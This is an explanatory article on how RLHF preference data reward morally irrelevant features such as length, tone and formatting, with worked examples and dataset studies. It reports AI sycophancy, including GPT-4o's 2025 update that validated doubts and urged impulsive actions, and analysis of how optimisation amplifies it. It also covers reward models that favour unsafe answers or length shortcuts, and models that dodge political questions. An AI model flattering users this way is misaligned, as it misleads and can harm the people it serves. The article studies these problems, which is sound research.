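# Morally Irrelevant Features Rewarded by Human Preference Data

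## How do human ratings train a model, and what would make a rewarded feature morally irrelevant?

Developers of conversational AI models usually train them, at a late stage, on human judgments about which of two answers is better. The raters who make these judgments may be paid workers, volunteers, or ordinary users who vote on answers while using a product. Their recorded choices are called preference data, and preference-based training adjusts a model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Researchers have found that these choices depend partly on features that seem to have no bearing on right and wrong, such as an answer's length or confident tone. The same training shapes what a model says about moral questions and how it treats the people who ask them, so such features may have influenced that behavior too.

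In a hypothetical case, a user writes that a colleague, who is also a friend, has been padding expense claims, and asks what to do. One answer says in two sentences that it is hard to be sure from outside, but talking to the friend first is probably best. The other takes six paragraphs with headings, doesn't hedge, and recommends reporting the friend today because honesty toward an employer comes before loyalty to a friend. A rater picks the second answer. The resulting record shows only which answer won, not whether the rater agreed about reporting friends, trusted the firm tone, or took the length as a sign of care. Training on that record pushes the model toward long answers, firm answers, and answers that put employers before friends.

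Real preference data also leave the rater's reasons unclear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of many models' answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater chose the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more hedged. It is reasonable to guess that the rater chose it for its accuracy, but the vote alone doesn't confirm this.

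### From a vote to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate good example answers. Liu and Shi explain in their survey that imitation is limited because qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So in the next stage, someone supplies a prompt, the model generates two or more answers, and a rater compares them and chooses one. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list other formats, including yes-or-no verdicts and free written comments, and reproduce a ChatGPT screen on which an ordinary user picks between two responses. When several raters judge the same answers, developers combine their verdicts, for instance by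 majority.

The choices then train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single score, how much raters would like an answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 0.5 higher, its chance is about 62%, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

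In that search, one vote rewards every feature that sets the winner apart. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues give, a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose there are three features (length, firmness, and advice to report the friend) and every weight starts at zero, so the formula predicts an even split between two answers. If the rater picks the answer that is longer, firmer, and advises reporting, the training step raises all three weights, each in proportion to how much more of that feature the winner had. Training can separate the three only if the data include other pairs, in which a long answer hesitates or a short one recommends reporting. Without such pairs, collecting more of the same data will not help.

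In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model was equally likely to give two answers whose scores differ by 0.5. At β = 1, it now favours the better-scoring answer over the other 62% of the time, which matches the raters' own split. At β = 4, it does so 88% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a mild preference among raters, which is why Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during optimisation.

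Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shorter method that trains the model directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with a measure of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since DPO training began. The difficulty with the expenses case remains, because the votes are the same.

### Raters, reward models and trained models

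"Human feedback favours confident answers" can mean that raters choose confident answers, that reward models score them higher, or that trained models give more of them. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Evidence about raters comes from regularities in preference data, which need to be interpreted with caution. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, point out that a feature can correlate with raters' choices without causing them, and that a model can still learn it. Raters' choices also don't always express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was in front of them. Some of the resulting variation depends on the wording of a question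 or the order of the options, and a model should not learn it.

A reward model can carry leanings that no rater put there, because developers build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Across ten reward models and 54 such prompts, the difference between words of affection and words of achievement was of medium size (a Cohen's d of about 0.4), and the researchers traced it back to the pretrained models. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models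 on identical data. It therefore makes sense to check whether a moral leaning in a reward model was there before the first rating.

The fitting procedure also affects how answers are ranked. According to a theorem in Halpern's survey, a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and free choice of scores ranks answers by their average chance of beating another candidate, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Suppose that length and tone play no role in the padded expenses example, and that 55% of raters rank the advice as report, then talk first, then ignore it, while 45% rank it as talk first, then ignore it, then report. A majority prefers reporting to talking. But reporting wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, whereas talking wins 45% against reporting and all of them against ignoring, an average of 72.5%, so the reward model ranks talking first. That may be a good result,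 since it spares the minority the answer they like least. But it comes from a rule for combining votes, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might mistake it for a shared moral conviction.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimising against a reward model makes a behaviour more frequent. The paper studies sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a person when the case calls for correction or qualification, but its result covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or lacks. The size of the change depends on the reward gap between the two kinds of answer and on how often the model showed the behaviour before optimisation. With a constant gap of 0.5 and β = 1, a behaviour that appeared in half of the model's answers rises to 62%, while one that appeared in 1% rises only to about 1.6%. So a clear bias in the reward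 model may barely show in a model that rarely had the behaviour to begin with. Under strong optimisation, though, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can make a behaviour more frequent even when answers that show it score worse on average.

### Moral positions and the treatment of people

A moral disposition here means a model's stable tendency to take certain moral positions or to treat people in certain ways. A position is something the model states, such as that one should report a dishonest friend. Treatment is how the model deals with the person asking, such as whether it is candid or flattering and whether it defers to their view or challenges it. The two can conflict, as when a model states that flattery is wrong and then flatters the user.

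The second kind of problem occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A model can do all of this without stating a moral view, so a questionnaire about its ethical opinions might not have revealed the problem.

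Developers test political fairness and frankness separately. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports both kinds of test for Claude Sonnet 5.5. One test gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measured whether it answered both equally well. It scored 97.9%, compared with 86.2% for the previous version. In the other test, an AI reviewer checked about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. The new version improved on seven and did about as well as its predecessor on the eighth, which was dodging sensitive political and social questions or answering them too cautiously. Fairness between political sides improved without a similar gain in frankness on these topics, which is a fair reason to test them separately.

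The distinction also affects which features count as irrelevant. A confident tone is irrelevant to whether one should report a friend, but it matters for candour, because a model that sounds sure when it has poor grounds misleads the person it is talking to.

### Irrelevant to quality, or irrelevant to what is right

A feature can be irrelevant to how good an answer is, or to whether the answer's moral content is right. Often it is irrelevant in only one of these senses. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, with length held constant. Raters may have good reason to prefer such answers, since they are easier to read. Headings are therefore relevant to an answer's quality, but they have no bearing on whether it is right to advise someone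 to report a friend.

A more awkward case comes from Community Alignment, a dataset whose raters held conversations about values. Answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win-rate change of −34%, which measures how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature and length stays fixed. When Movva and Milli's team read the examples, the trouble seemed to be that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Marking down off-topic answers is a sound judgment of quality, but a reward model could learn from it that environmental concern is a fault, and apply this to questions where the environment matters a great deal.

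Some rewarded features are not irrelevant in either sense. LMArena voters also marked down refusals by 31 points, often when the refused request was toxic and the rival answer was unsafe. Whether to help with a harmful request is a moral question, so if those voters were wrong, they misjudged the moral question itself rather than being swayed by something irrelevant to it.

How much an irrelevant feature matters depends on what the developers wanted ratings for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about some fact, including what a community believes. Or, as a representative panel, they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves. If a panel with authority over style prefers long answers, that preference gives designers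 a reason to make the model write them. The same preference is no evidence about whether to report a friend. On Coyne's account, authority gives designers reasons to act, whereas evidence gives them reasons to believe, and a panel's decision about what a model will say about loyalty does not make the model's statements true.

Philosophers call an influence on a belief irrelevant when it has no bearing on whether the belief is true, and they disagree about when learning of such an influence should reduce confidence in the belief. For AI models, the empirical question is how much a model's moral dispositions are affected by a response's length, confidence, and agreement with the rater, and by the rater's own background and working conditions. The philosophical question is whether such effects, if they do occur, undermine the moral views and habits that the training produced.

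### Ratings alongside written principles

Human ratings are now one of several training signals. OpenAI trains on a mixture of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a written statement of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. Anthropic showed in 2022 that an AI model could rate answers for harmlessness itself, guided by a list of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models, and explained that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic still pays workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training models for "sovereign AI", describes a mixture in which subject experts edit or rewrite a model's answers to fit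 a written constitution, other AI models produce further rewrites, and DPO then treats the constitution-guided version as the chosen answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. Observing a trait in a finished commercial model is therefore not enough to attribute it to human raters. That requires the preference data themselves, or an experiment that changes only the ratings.

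## How can one find out what raters reward?

Researchers have three main ways to find out which features raters reward. They can name some features in advance, measure them in every answer, and use regression to see which ones go with higher ratings. They can let an algorithm search the preference data for features that nobody named. Or they can run an experiment by writing two versions of an answer that differ only in one feature and seeing which version raters choose. The first two methods find only correlations, while the experiment can show that the feature itself affected raters' choices. However, the experiment can test only features that someone thought to vary.

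### Four sets of preference data

Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets, and the raters in each had a different task.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic built HH-RLHF, a dataset named for "helpful and harmless". Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In one part of the data they chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which developers treat as the rejected one when they train a model to be harmless. Workers mostly followed their own intuitions, and Anthropic did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

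On Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena, visitors write their own prompts and compare answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. The site gives voters no grading rubric. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that a consistent rubric would be hard to set for so many different people. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

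In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked participants how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them. Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer with a slider. The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings.

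*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which paid raters chose the best of four answers and, for 44% of comparisons, explained their choice in writing. For each opening prompt, a model instructed to represent diverse values wrote three of the answers together, and the fourth was an ordinary answer.

| Dataset | Raters | Task | Size |
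|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, mostly in the US | Choose one of two answers | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors, about 90,000 by January 2024 | Vote between two unnamed models | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | Score each answer from 1 to 100 | 8,011 conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choose the best of four answers | 233,319 comparisons |

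### Measuring named features

PRISM lets researchers compare what people say they value with what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers to opening prompts, rated by the 1,396 participants who went on to hold conversations. They computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were rough measures of qualities in the survey. For example, they counted phrases such as "on the other hand" as a sign that an answer covered several viewpoints. The other five, which were not in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

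Their regression has this form:

rating = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect

Because of the baseline, the analysis compares only answers that the same person rated in the same conversation, so differences between people or topics cannot produce the result. The last two terms control for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

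These two terms explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the measures of the surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The features that nobody had asked about therefore predicted ratings at least as well as the text measures of what people said they valued. Neither set explained much, and all twelve together still left about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The figures may understate the role of such features because the model effect absorbs any feature common to all of a model's answers.

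Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. Refusals and disclaimers lowered a rating by 2.1 points for each standard deviation, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points). Cautionary phrases were a poor measure of safety, because they had almost no relation to how safe participants judged an answer to be. Their tiny effect on ratings therefore doesn't show that participants ignored safety, whose importance they had put at 80 out of 100 on average.

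This problem affects any comparison of stated preferences, which people report, with revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Kirk and colleagues call PRISM's ratings "contextual preferences" instead of "revealed preferences", because economists use the second term for the assumptions that allow such an inference. Their caution seems right, since a rating doesn't show which feature of an answer led to it.

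Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who considered a quality more important also rewarded it more. With the text measures, they found no clear link: the average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. When they instead used other participants' ratings of how well each model did on that quality, the average effect was 0.93 points. For example, someone who cared especially about safety tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found safe. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it does not just reflect some models being better overall. People seem to reward something close to what they say they value, but they may recognise it by cues that researchers would not think to measure.

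Asking raters to explain each choice doesn't reliably show what they reward either. PRISM participants rated reasons such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". Their ratings were strongly associated with how well they thought the answer did on the same quality (0.55, standardised), but had little relation to the measured features of the text (0.03 for the matching feature). A rater swayed by headings might sincerely report choosing the more helpful answer.

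### Discovering features automatically

A regression on named features misses any feature the researchers didn't list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* addresses this with a procedure that builds its own list. Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets, including the four above, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

The procedure starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's list from answer A's gives a numerical record of how the two differ, but people can't interpret these numbers directly.

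A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to compress and rebuild each difference. It has 32 features but can use only about four for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to capture one recurring kind of difference, such as only one answer having headings. A feature's value is positive if A shows it more, negative if B does, and zero if it doesn't apply.

To describe each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for it and writes a short phrase, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these judgments correlate reliably with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 pass in an average dataset. The descriptions that pass are still approximate. On Chatbot Arena, the refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs,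 but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γd)

In this formula, z is the feature's value for the pair, d is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The weight β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning once length is accounted for. The win-rate change is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more. A change of −31 points therefore means that an answer with the feature wins roughly 35% of the time against a rival without it, not the 19% one would get by subtracting 31 from 50.

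Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between the answers in a dataset its *measurable* preferences. If the answers never differ in some feature, adding more raters can't show whether people care about it. The measurable preferences that also predict the raters' votes are the dataset's *expressed* preferences.

Raters can't show which values they prefer if the answers they compare all express the same ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if a model writes only secular answers, raters can't choose a religious answer. In a test with everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one that leaned toward traditional values, averaged across models. Instructing the models to write four answers with diverse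 values raised this to 60%. Existing datasets also differ in this respect. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions for values conversations, but PRISM's answers differ mostly in style and in whether the model engages with a topic at all, while Community Alignment's differ more in the values they express.

Movva and colleagues first tested how well their features predict raters' choices, compared with a reward model trained on the same data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766. Averaged across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features leave out much of what drove the choices in HH-RLHF.

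They also compared the features with 5,000 explanations written by Community Alignment raters. An AI judge found that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The judge counted a mention even when the rater's view was the opposite of the feature's label, so a match shows only that the rater had considered the feature. This is a weaker check than prediction, given that stated reasons in PRISM corresponded only weakly to the text.

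Other automatic methods can give different results. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain the raters' choices. When Movva's team ran it on the Chatbot Arena data, the method did not detect the voters' preference for unsafe answers.

### Refusals, abortion and sustainability

That preference shows up on Chatbot Arena, where refusals lost 31 points. Answers that avoided sexual roleplay or description lost 14 points, and the result held when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lost 14 points.

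The preference for refusals in HH-RLHF partly reflects Anthropic's instructions, so it does not show that the dataset's workers had stricter morals than Arena's voters. The two groups answered different questions. An Arena voter had written the request and probably wanted an answer to it. A worker on the harmfulness part of HH-RLHF had to identify the more harmful answer, so one who enjoyed that answer would have left the same record as one who found it appalling.

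In PRISM, answers that gave substantive information when asked about abortion gained 11 points, although this feature was active in only 4% of pairs. Answers that lacked substantive information about Israel and Palestine lost 18 points, and answers that declined to express an opinion on controversial topics lost 14. These figures show that participants wanted the model to engage. They don't measure participants' views on abortion, because the answers differed in how much information they gave, not in which side they took.

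Answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, seemingly mostly because they strayed off topic. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another asked for help with building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Answers that stressed community ties or technology also lost about 20 points each, which supports the view that raters were marking down digressions. The way Meta produced the answers may have caused some of these digressions, since a model that has to express diverse values will sometimes bring them into questions that don't call for them. Raters' attitudes probably contributed too, because the penalty for sustainability varied with their politics and country.

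The largest gain in Community Alignment, 36 points, went to answers that gave practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or social one. This preference is sensible for a question about outfits. But as with sustainability, a reward model could learn to favor the same kind of answer where ethics matters, such as in the question about the dishonest friend.

### From correlation to cause

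The expenses case also shows how raters can favour moral content by accident. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers about the friend. In each pair, one answer advises reporting and the other advises against it, and the raters always choose the better organised one. If the answer that advises reporting is better organised in 80 pairs, reporting has a win-rate change of +60 points, even though no rater cared about the advice. The effect disappears if researchers also measure how well organised the answers are and control for it. If they don't, they can't detect the mistake from their results. Movva and colleagues control for length in this way, but not for accuracy or for how well an answer fits the prompt.

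A reward model trained on these votes can make the same mistake, because it is trained only to predict them. If it can detect the advice but not the quality of the organisation, the Bradley-Terry formula will give reporting a score advantage of about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents the general problem as a diagram in which the predicted score depends both on features that matter to the true reward and on features that don't, such as length or style. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the irrelevant features from affecting the score. Tied votes can help, since a tie between two answers that differ in some feature is evidence that the feature didn't decide the vote. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes a way to pick the ties that are most useful for this. HH-RLHF contains no ties,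 because Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

One can test what a model learned from votes by changing the votes and retraining it. Movva's team trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena data and gave it a safety test on which guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it was systematically choosing unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained it again. The score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in other abilities. Since only those votes had changed, they must have caused much of the model's original preference for unsafe answers. The experiment doesn't show why people voted as they did. They may have disliked the refusals themselves or their preachy tone, or wanted what they had asked for.

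To find out what raters reward, researchers have to vary the answers that raters compare. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether raters slightly prefer certain words that language models overuse. The researchers made pairs of abstracts with nearly the same content and length, one of which contained more of these words, and used the 30 pairs with the largest difference. A version could still count as having more of these words because it contained a term like "radar", which is unlikely to sway anyone, and such noise makes a real preference harder to detect. The researchers note that the ideal test would use tens of thousands of random pairs.

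Moral advice is harder to vary cleanly than vocabulary, because a firmer tone can change the advice itself. In the expenses case, an experiment would need at least four answers: advice to report the friend and advice to talk to the friend first, each in a firm and a hesitant version of the same length. If raters chose the firm version of both, tone would explain at least part of their choices. Votes for reporting in ordinary data, where tone and advice often go together, would then be weaker evidence of what raters think about reporting a friend.

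## Do raters reward length?

In the datasets researchers have checked, raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, usually in 55% to 60% of comparisons. This preference drew attention when Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains they had measured from training with a reward model.

The researchers trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used each reward model to train a Llama model. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes from users of technical forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions to do badly. The Llama model's answers grew longer with all three datasets, and with WebGPT they went from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of a word).

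They then replaced the reward model with a formula that takes account of nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer gets the highest reward when its length matches the target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. AI judges, used in place of human raters, compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

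| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of reward-model score with length | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

Only the WebGPT row is based on people who compared answers for the purpose. The AI judges may also favour long answers, as Singhal's team acknowledged, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, these were longer than the answers from length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Length-only training without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did little better, at 53% and 51%. The researchers suspect the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its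 answers by describing more. If so, the judges were partly rewarding fuller answers, and the finding is mainly a criticism of the reward models, which added almost nothing beyond what a word count provides.

### A slight preference and a large effect

The difference in length between chosen and rejected answers can be very small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that chosen texts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The examples printed in the paper include the earlier conversation, which both texts share, so the gap between the replies themselves is proportionally larger. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives averages of 79.6 tokens for preferred replies and 75.7 for rejected ones, a difference of 5%. Yet when Park and colleagues trained a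 model on these data with DPO, its answers were about twice as long as those in the dataset.

Some of this growth begins in the reward model. Singhal's team tracked the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning the model learned little from them. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. Length is easy to detect, while raters' other reasons are varied and noisy, so a reward model can depend on length much more heavily than the raters did.

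Optimisation then adds to the effect. Suppose that an answer with 50 extra tokens wins 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score advantage of 0.24, or about 0.005 per token. Suppose also that the reward model applies this rate at every length, and that the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), as in the ideal case described earlier, then:

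increase in average length = β × score per token × variance of length

If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, as preferred replies in HH-RLHF do, the increase is about 26 tokens at β = 1 and 106 at β = 4. An increase of 106 tokens would more than double an average length of 80, even though the raters in this example only mildly preferred 50 extra tokens.

In real reward models, the effect of extra length depends on how long the answer already is. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones.

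DPO may also add a length bias of its own. It implicitly scores an answer by summing one term per token, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that this sum tends to grow with length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and a correction that shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. To the extent that DPO itself favours longer answers, the verbosity of a model trained with it comes from the training method rather than the raters.

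More recent reward models seem to depend less on length. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of several hundred general requests, and measured how strongly five reward models' scores correlated with length among answers to the same request. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.17, and the oldest model had the highest. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal's team found, because the prompts and answers differ, but the gap is large. Ordinary training against one of the recent reward models lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens, though the run was short and capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The early result is best read as evidence that training on human ratings can make a model long-winded, not that it always does.

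### When longer answers are better

In the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, compared with 3.69 points for answers one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the difference for length was only 1.84 points.

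In written comments after their conversations, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because Chen's team used simple text rules that missed most indirect requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations valued length less. One standard deviation more of such requests, net of requests for longer answers, was associated with a 0.78-point drop in the value of length. The link held when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. It is modest, since someone one standard deviation above average would still tend to rate longer answers higher. But it suggests that the reward for length partly reflects a lasting preference that people can put into words, and not just a failure to notice padding.

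Length also mattered more in conversations about controversial topics, where a standard deviation of length counted for 1.68 more rating points. This is the result closest to moral advice, and its interpretation depends on what the extra words contained.

In the case of the padded expense claims, a longer answer might point out that the friend may have misunderstood the rules, that other colleagues could get the blame, or that the user's job may require reporting. These points affect what the user should do, so a rater who prefers the longer answer because of them is responding to something morally relevant, and length is only a rough sign of it. The extra words might instead be hedges, such as an admission that the situation is hard to judge from outside. Hedges affect how candid the model is, and they improve the answer if the uncertainty is real. Or the answer might say four times that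 honesty is important, in which case the extra length is morally irrelevant.

PRISM gives some support to the first possibility. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. The link between length and perceived viewpoints held even though the analysis separately counted phrases such as "on the other hand". The longer answers may have contained viewpoints that the phrase count missed, or they may only have looked more thorough, and the data can't show which. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, because PRISM instructed the models to limit them to 50. At that length, one more sentence can easily add a new consideration, so the ratings are poor evidence about whether people would prefer 600 words of moral advice to 300.

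### Taking length out of the score

If length sometimes indicates useful content, removing its influence discards useful information. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model then predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. But on Stack, the balanced data led to a model that gave much shorter answers, which the AI judges preferred to the ordinary model's 57% of the time.

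A fall in accuracy after a correction for length is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues point out that the chosen answer was longer in 58% of their HH-RLHF test pairs, so a reward model can gain accuracy by favouring length alone. Their correction made the reward model less accurate when the longer answer had won and more accurate when the shorter one had, and overall accuracy fell slightly. They take this as a sign that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut, which is plausible, but a model that ignored useful detail would show the same pattern.

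Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right correction depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation fit for a five-year-old usually wants some detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. Their reward model adds three scoring parts to one language model. The first scores quality, and training pushes its scores towards having no correlation with length. The second scores length, and training pushes its scores to follow the token count. The third reads only the prompt and decides how much length should matter:

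total score = quality score + (weight for this prompt × length score)

On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.02, while accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.2%. Balancing the data reduced accuracy to 59.1%, and an earlier method that corrects for length in the same way for every prompt reduced it to 57.9%. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 228 after training with the new one. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the model trained with the new reward model won 37%, lost 28% and tied the rest against the model trained with the ordinary one.

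These results show that one can reduce verbosity without losing accuracy. They are weaker evidence that the raters' preference for length was legitimate. Bu's team decided which questions call for length by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so they could have included a question just because padding had fooled the rater.

Rewriting the answers separates content from wordiness more directly. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create versions of an answer that differ in length but not meaning, and versions that differ in content but have roughly the same length. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

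In the expenses case, suppose the reward model prefers the six-paragraph answer, which advises reporting the friend, to the two-sentence answer, which advises talking first. The researchers would shorten the first answer to two sentences without changing its advice, lengthen the second, and score the pairs again. They would make several such comparisons, and if the ranking flipped in more than half, they would conclude that length had driven the original preference. They would then retrain the reward model on pairs of equal length in which the advice to talk first wins. They would also add pairs in which an answer beats an equally long version of itself with some of the substance removed. According to Kim and colleagues, the method reduced length bias in the scores and made the trained model's answers more concise.

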